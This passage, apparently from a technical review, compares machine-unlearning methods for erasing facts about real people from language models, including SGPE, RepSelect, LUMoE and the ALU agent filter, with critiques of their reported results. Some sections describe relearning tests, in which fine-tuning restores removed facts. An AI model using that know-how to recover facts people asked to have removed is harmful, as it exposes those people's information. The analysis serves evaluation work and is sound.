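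In another test, they removed only the Salem witch trials and retrained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions. At most one of the remaining answers came back. Both results are encouraging, but the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars have little in common. Relearning might spread further between people, because questions about people often take the same form, such as where someone was born.

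Some other removals were much easier to reverse. After gradient ascent with a retain set, worst-case accuracy on the five events was 2%, but fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it to 51%. The same fine-tuning raised JensUn's score only from 0% to 3%. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 23%, although a version with twice as many removal steps stayed at 3%. A provider might therefore restore removed facts without training on any of the targets.

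In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested whether models could relearn removed information about real people. Their method avoids changing weights along directions that the targets' texts share with other text. They removed the first ten people in RWKU together from each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7 billion parameters). The forget set contained 801 passages about these ten people, and the retain set contained passages about the next ten. After the removal, they retrained each model on a random half of the forget passages for ten passes and recorded its highest score on 164 fill-in-the-blank prompts.

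RepSelect was the most resistant method on all three models. Across these tests and similar ones on four other kinds of content, it lowered the probability of the unwanted answers after retraining by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. The ratio is so large partly because every method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary text had changed by a small fixed amount, and most runs of the other methods had removed almost nothing by then.

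With one version of RepSelect on Qwen3.5 9B, the correct answers still had an average probability of 23.8% after retraining, so the facts about people had not all disappeared. If each person had the same number of prompts, this average could mean about 24% for each of the ten people, or 79% for three people and almost zero for the other seven.

The test also doesn't show whether relearning one person restores the model's knowledge of another, because a random half of the passages is likely to include text about all ten. Sondej and colleagues could test this by retraining the model on every passage about five of the people and asking it only about the other five. Repeating the test with different groups of five would show whether knowledge of some people returns more easily than knowledge of others.

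### Scores for each person

A batch study could report, for each person, the number of questions and the scores before removal, after removal, and after relearning. It could also give the amount of training text and the share of its facts that the model stated consistently, so readers could see whether poor coverage or invented facts explain a poor result. For the whole batch, the most useful additions would be the worst individual score and the number of people above a stated limit. Results from several random seeds would show whether the same people remain in the model each time.

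A person's score is imprecise when it rests on only a few questions. If a model fails all 14 questions about a person, it could still answer up to 19% of similar questions correctly, at 95% confidence. With only four questions, the limit is 53%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 questions about separate facts. PRMU has about 47 text prompts per person, but some of them test the same fact in different ways.

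The worst score in a large batch will look bad by chance. Suppose a batch has 100 people, each tested with 14 questions about different facts, and every fact has a 6.1% probability of surviving removal. More than half the time, at least one person would have four or more surviving facts, or at least 29%. A study would need to compare its worst scores with those expected by chance before concluding that some people are harder to remove.

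Chen and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Sondej and colleagues report their main batch results as averages. Bushipaka and colleagues come closer to showing whether removal holds for each person, because they examined individual targets in their batch of 20 little-known people. But they first fine-tuned the model on the test questions, which would have evened out differences in how well it knew each person. They also trained the removal on questions about the facts they tested, so their results don't show how evenly removal would work across a batch when the model has to write the forget set itself.

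## Methods that keep removals apart

Most of the removals described so far change weights that the model uses for every question. Some newer methods restrict the directions in which the weights can move, and others apply a change only when a question seems to concern a target. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and control the model's answers at run time.

### SGPE: a protected edit with a gate

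Chen and colleagues built SGPE (Similarity-Gated Projection Editing) as a baseline for PRMU. As in the rest of PRMU, the developer supplies each target's name and a photograph, and the model writes the training text. For each prompt-and-answer pair in that text, the model also writes an alternative answer close in meaning to the original.

For each pair i, SGPE searches for a small change zᵢ to one layer's output that makes the alternative answer more likely than the original. The loss rewards the alternative, penalizes the original and limits the size of the change. It also includes an extra penalty that applies until the alternative beats the original by a set margin.

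The next step is to find a change to the layer's weights W that produces these output changes. Let each column of K be the layer's input for one training text, and let each column of Z be the matching zᵢ. The developer also runs general prompts through the model and records the main directions, B, of the layer's inputs for them. SGPE removes those directions from K and computes the edit:

K̃ = (I − BBᵀ) K

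ΔW = η · Z (K̃ᵀK̃ + ρI)⁻¹ K̃ᵀ

Here η sets the strength of the edit, and ρ is a small number that keeps the matrix inverse stable. The approach comes from closed-form knowledge-editing methods such as MEMIT, which makes many edits in one batch, and AlphaEdit, which confines edits to a protected "null space". *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both as removal methods.

Suppose a layer has three input directions and general prompts use only the first. If King's input is (3, 1, 0), the projection reduces it to (0, 1, 0). A general prompt with input (5, 0, 0) has no component in that direction, so the edit doesn't affect it. But a question about another novelist, with input (3, 0.8, 0.6), receives 80% of King's edit. The projection protects only the directions that general prompts use, and these may not include the ones novelists share.

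The matrix inverse corrects for overlap between the targets' own inputs, so each target receives roughly the intended change, but it doesn't fully protect anyone else. Suppose 150 targets go into one update, each input has length 1 after the projection, and any two people's inputs have a dot product of 0.04. A retained person then receives 0.6% of each target's change. Together, these add up to 86% of a full edit if all the changes point the same way, or about 7% if they are at right angles to one another.

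The gate is meant to catch what the projection misses. SGPE stores examples of how the model represents each target, along with background examples, and compares every new prompt with them:

s_text = similarity to target examples − similarity to background examples

s_image = similarity to target images

g = σ((s − τ)/T)

output = W h + g · ΔW h

Here h is the layer's input, τ is the threshold and T sets how sharply the gate opens. The model behaves as it did before the edit when g is near 0, and the edit applies in full when g is near 1.

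### SGPE on 150 people

The table shows Qwen3-VL 8B's scores before and after SGPE removed 150 people in one batch.

| Prompt | Targets | Neighbours | Unrelated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 0.777 → 0.399 | 0.752 → 0.578 | 0.763 → 0.605 |
| Text adversarial | 0.820 → 0.662 | 0.810 → 0.743 | 0.815 → 0.757 |
| Image questions | 0.647 → 0.368 | 0.596 → 0.346 | 0.629 → 0.352 |
| Image adversarial | 0.732 → 0.634 | 0.671 → 0.576 | 0.691 → 0.595 |

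Compared with gradient ascent, scores on text questions fell about twice as far for the targets and by nearly the same amount for everyone else. The score on MMBench, the general test of image understanding, stayed at 0.900. On image questions, however, scores fell almost as far for neighbours and unrelated people as for the targets.

A possible reason is that the gate's text score subtracts similarity to background examples but its image score doesn't, so an ordinary portrait of anyone might score highly. More targets would make false matches more likely. If a photograph of someone else had a 0.5% chance of matching each target, independently, it would match at least one of 150 targets 53% of the time. The effect of the number of targets would also explain why SGPE was selective on image questions when it removed one person at a time.

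The text results also depend on the kind of prompt. The targets' score on fill-in-the-blank prompts fell only from 0.712 to 0.703, and their multiple-choice accuracy only from 0.946 to 0.945. The model could still produce most of the facts when the prompt wasn't an open question.

SGPE worked better on text with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The targets' score fell from 0.606 to 0.119 on questions and from 0.673 to 0.335 on blanks, while unrelated people's score on questions fell from 0.587 to 0.480. Image questions were again a problem, because the score fell almost as much for unrelated people (0.099) as for targets (0.114).

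### What each part of SGPE contributes

Chen and colleagues removed one part of SGPE at a time and repeated the batch of 150 on Qwen3-VL 8B.

| Version | Targets, text questions | Targets, image questions | Neighbours, text questions | Neighbours, image questions | Neighbours, text adversarial | Neighbours, image adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.777 | 0.647 | 0.752 | 0.596 | 0.810 | 0.671 |
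| Full SGPE | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.578 | 0.346 | 0.743 | 0.576 |
| No alternative answers | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.611 | 0.420 | 0.759 | 0.623 |
| No projection | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.586 | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.552 |

The researchers conclude that the alternative answers improve forgetting, and the results support this. But scores for neighbours were better on all four types of prompt without the alternative answers, so they seem mainly to make the edit stronger.

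The results conflict with the researchers' claim that removing the projection does more damage to neighbours. Without it, neighbours did worse on the adversarial prompts, but slightly better on text questions and much better on image questions. Their average over the four types was 0.561 with the projection and 0.582 without it, so the part of SGPE designed to protect other knowledge gave neighbours no overall benefit in this test.

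Removing the gate hardly changed the targets' score on text questions (0.394 without it, 0.399 with it), so the gate must have been open for most questions about them. Chen and colleagues report that removing it caused more damage elsewhere, which is consistent with the gate often being closed for other people. However, the image results show that it wasn't closed often enough.

### RepSelect: avoiding shared directions

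RepSelect, from Sondej and colleagues, has no gate, so its update affects every prompt. The developer supplies passages about the targets, and the method avoids the directions these share with other text in four steps:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the passages for one pass, so that the model produces the unwanted content more readily.
2. With the adapter active, add up the gradients over all the passages without changing the model's own weights.
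3. Find the directions that dominate the total gradient in each weight matrix, and shrink them.
4. Discard the adapter and apply the filtered gradient to the model in a single update.

The third step uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and gives each one a size λᵢ. RepSelect takes the 512 largest directions and multiplies the part of the gradient along each by λ_min/λᵢ, where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 sizes. If three directions had sizes 100, 10 and 1, it would keep 1%, 10% and 100% of the gradient along them. It does this for the layer's inputs and for the gradients at its output.

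Directions that recur across many passages add up, so they tend to be the largest. In a batch of biographies, they should include those for phrasing such as "was born in", which the model also uses for other people. The method might therefore help more with larger batches, but Sondej and colleagues removed only ten real people at once.

In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions for texts on biological hazards also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in the retain texts. RepSelect put about 6% of its measured weight change into these directions, compared with between 33% and 41% for the other removal methods. A smaller experiment, in Llama 3.2 1B, used facts that are closer to facts about people. The gradient for forgetting that Paris is the capital of France overlapped by 84% with those for other countries' capitals, but by only 7–10% with those for facts such as water containing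 hydrogen.

Without shrinking the shared directions, the method removed hardly anything before reaching the researchers' limit on changes to ordinary text. Leaving out the temporary adapter reduced the improvement on RWKU and on two tests of unwanted behaviour by between 14% and 66%.

Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version, which finds the dominant directions in the retain texts and divides by λᵢ² instead of λᵢ. For RWKU, this means avoiding directions the model uses for people it should still remember. After retraining, this version left Qwen3.5 9B's correct answers with an average probability of 23.8%, compared with 37.5% when the directions came from the forget texts. The reasoning is close to that of Huang and colleagues, whose ideal update also moves less in directions where the retain loss is sensitive.

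One RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes for the whole forget set. The altered models scored within 1–2% of the originals on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The main results don't include accuracy on RWKU's neighbours, so it is unclear how well avoiding shared directions protects people close to a target. If a neighbour shares a direction with only one target, that direction may contribute too little to the total gradient for RepSelect to shrink it.

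### Pairing targets with their own neighbours

A developer can also try to keep removals apart without changing the objective or restricting the update. Modular sampling, from Bushipaka and colleagues, pairs each target's questions with questions about that target's neighbours and assigns general questions to targets at random. The usual alternative, cyclic sampling, pairs questions without regard to the target.

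It helped most with DPO, where it improved forgetting. With gradient ascent and retain training, it lowered the forgetting score from 0.97 to 0.89 but raised the score on retained knowledge from 0.65 to 0.70.

Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that unrelated pairs make the gradients more erratic. However, each weight update averaged eight pairs, and the gradients of the forget and retain losses add together, so swapping partners within an update would change nothing. Pairing can matter only by changing which questions fall in the same update and how often each one appears.

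Modular pairing also changes how often each forget question is repeated. With cyclic sampling, each of the 98 forget questions appears about 18 times per pass. With modular sampling, if a target has five forget questions, each appears 20 times when the target has 100 neighbour questions but only eight times when it has 40. Some of the improvement with DPO may come from this change in repetition. Researchers could check by fixing the number of repetitions for every target and changing only the pairing.

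The method also needs each neighbour to belong clearly to one target. Bushipaka and colleagues acknowledge that shared attributes or contexts may blur the boundaries between real people. If two targets belonged to the same band, the developer would have to assign a third member to one target or the other, or include that person's questions twice. Each new target also requires a set of neighbour questions (about 75 per person in this study) and another training run.

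### Separate modules

The most direct way to keep removals apart would be to train and store a separate small module for each person. LoRA adapters suit this because each one is a set of added weights that a developer can switch on or off. Nobody appears to have trained one adapter per real person in a text-only language model and then tested the adapters together.

The nearest test is of LUMoE, a method for models that take images and text. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) train one adapter for each group of targets to make the model refuse questions about anyone or anything in that group. A second model, the router, reads each question and image and names the subject. If the name is on a group's list, the system loads that group's adapter. Otherwise, or if the router's output is uncertain, the original model answers.

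Li and colleagues tested this on 153 celebrities, divided into three groups. Refusal scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.00 out of 1, and scores on retained questions from 0.86 to 0.95. This is slightly more people than in PRMU's largest batch, but each adapter covered only about 51, and the underlying model stayed the same. The refusal score measures how well the model declines to answer, so it doesn't show whether the adapter would hide the facts if the router missed the name.

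Their main test used 127 well-known subjects in four groups, including animals, films and companies as well as people. When the researchers dropped the router and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA to refuse one group after another, the model increasingly refused questions it should have answered. Its score on the first group's retained questions fell from 0.51 after the first removal to 0.27 after the fourth. With the router, the score stayed at 0.93, so most of the protection seems to come from recognizing the subject correctly.

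Even a router with a small average error can considerably worsen results for particular people. Li and colleagues mainly used GLM-4V-Plus, a commercial model, as the router. When they used two smaller open models instead, the score on one group's retained questions fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one and 0.73 with the other, although both models' average accuracy was at least 97%.

Each adapter took about 11 minutes to train and took up about 170 megabytes. At that rate, 150 separate adapters would need about 27 hours of training and 25 gigabytes of storage, which is more than a typical 7-billion-parameter model takes up. Adapters for single people could probably be smaller. In use, identifying the subject of each question takes about two seconds, and merging a stored adapter takes about four.

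A developer could avoid the router by adding all the adapters to the model permanently. *UnGuide* (2025) did this in an image generator with two adapters, one for dogs and one for Vincent van Gogh's style. But then every adapter affects every prompt, and the adapters can interfere with one another again. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that reduces this interference by keeping each new adapter orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones.

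The number of input directions in a layer limits how many adapters can be kept completely separate. An adapter of rank 32, the size Li and colleagues used, can respond to 32 independent directions, so a layer with 4,096 input directions has room for at most 128 such adapters without overlap. A batch of 150 people would need smaller adapters or some overlap.

### Instructions and steering at run time

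Run-time methods don't change the weights, so they avoid interference there. The simplest is to instruct the model to forget the target, which Jin and colleagues tested with one name at a time. On Llama 3 8B, the score on targets fell from 79.6 to 12.8, lower than with any method that changed the weights. The score on ordinary questions about the targets fell from 76.4 to 1.9, but the score on fill-in-the-blank prompts fell only to 26.2.

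The instruction was less selective than the best training methods. For every point the targets lost, neighbours lost 0.52 points, compared with 0.34 for NPO. Its effect also depended on how well the model followed instructions. On Phi-3 Mini, the targets' score fell only from 51.8 to 36.0, and their score on blanks hardly changed.

Jin and colleagues also tried steering the model's internal activity. They prompted the model as an expert on the target and as a novice, recorded the difference in its hidden states, and used it to push later answers toward the novice's. This leaves the weights unchanged, but because it applies to every prompt, it can also damage answers on other subjects. On Llama 3 8B, the targets' score fell to 34.8, but the neighbours' score also fell, from 90.7 to 42.6, and the score on TriviaQA's general facts fell from 53.5 to 17.9.

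### Filtering answers against a list of names

A filter can handle many people because the developer only has to add names to a list. Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, describe a system called ALU in which four language-model agents handle each answer:

1. One agent answers the question normally.
2. Another looks for direct or indirect references to anyone on the list and, for each person it finds, writes five versions of the answer without them.
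3. A critic, GPT-4o, rates each version from 1 to 5 for removing the target and remaining useful.
4. A final agent combines the best versions, or refuses if their average rating is too low.

ALU checks the answer as well as the question, so it can catch a target whom the user never mentioned. Sanyal and Mandal give the example of a question about Viktor Krum at the Yule Ball in the Harry Potter books, when the target is his dance partner, Hermione Granger.

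The test of ALU covered all 100 little-known people in WPU and used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The table compares ALU with a method that alters the prompt and with a single model that checks answers. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | Targets before | Targets after | Retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt | 1.000 | 0.227 | 0.790 |
| Single checking model | 1.000 | 0.115 | 0.553 |
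| ALU | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.986 |

This is the strongest result for a long list of real people, although the perfect starting scores suggest that the test included only questions the model already answered exactly. A score of zero means only that the final answer didn't repeat the reference, and the first agent still produced the facts each time.

Sanyal and Mandal also report that ALU works with up to 1,000 targets, but this doesn't establish that it works for 1,000 real people. Their benchmarks cover 100 real people (WPU), 200 invented authors (TOFU) and hazardous knowledge. An experiment can give the filter a list of 1,000 names, to test whether it still finds a target among them, without asking questions about all 1,000 people. ALU's results are therefore clear for at most 100 real people, those in WPU.

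Sanyal and Mandal describe the running time as effectively constant however long the list is. But the work grows with the number of targets an answer mentions. If it mentions three, the second agent writes 15 versions instead of five, and the critic has to rate them all. Each answer also takes several more model calls than an unfiltered one.

A list of names also can't distinguish two people with the same name unless the developer adds a description. It is a record of everyone who asked to be forgotten, and the system has to consult it whenever someone asks a question. If GPT-4o is the critic, an outside company may receive both the names and the unfiltered answers.

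### Adding people, and where the facts remain

The scores in this table come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The second column shows each design's largest clear test on real people.

| Design | People tested | Forgetting | Effect on others | To add a person | Original facts still available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPE | 150 together | Text questions: 0.777 → 0.399 | Neighbours: 0.752 → 0.578 | Generate texts, extend the edit and gate | Yes, with the gate closed |
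| RepSelect | 10 together | Best of six methods after retraining | MMLU within 1–2% of the original | Run again, 5–20 minutes per run | Partly |
| Modular sampling with DPO | 20 together | 0.30 → 0.82 (higher is better) | Retained knowledge: 0.73 → 0.79 | Write neighbour questions, train again | Not tested |
| LUMoE | 153 in three groups | Refusals: 0.98–1.00 | Retained questions: 0.86–0.95 | Train an adapter, about 11 minutes | Yes, without the adapter |
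| Instruction | 1 at a time | 79.6 → 12.8 | Neighbours: 90.7 → 55.7 | Add a name to the instruction | Yes |
| ALU | 100 on one list | 1.000 → 0.000 | Retained material: 0.986 | Add a name to the list | Yes |

The designs that make it easiest to add a person generally leave the facts in the model, so *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, classes ALU as control over responses at run time. The provider can pass every answer through the filter if users can reach the model only through its service, but if it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. The same applies to SGPE's gate and LUMoE's adapters.

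Keeping removals separate also makes them easier to reverse. If Stephen King withdrew his request, a provider using ALU could delete his name from the list without affecting anyone else's removal. With LUMoE, it could remove him from the router's list, and questions about him would go back to the original model. After RepSelect or ordinary batch training, the provider would have to train the model on King again or repeat the removal without him, and either could change how well the model had forgotten the others.
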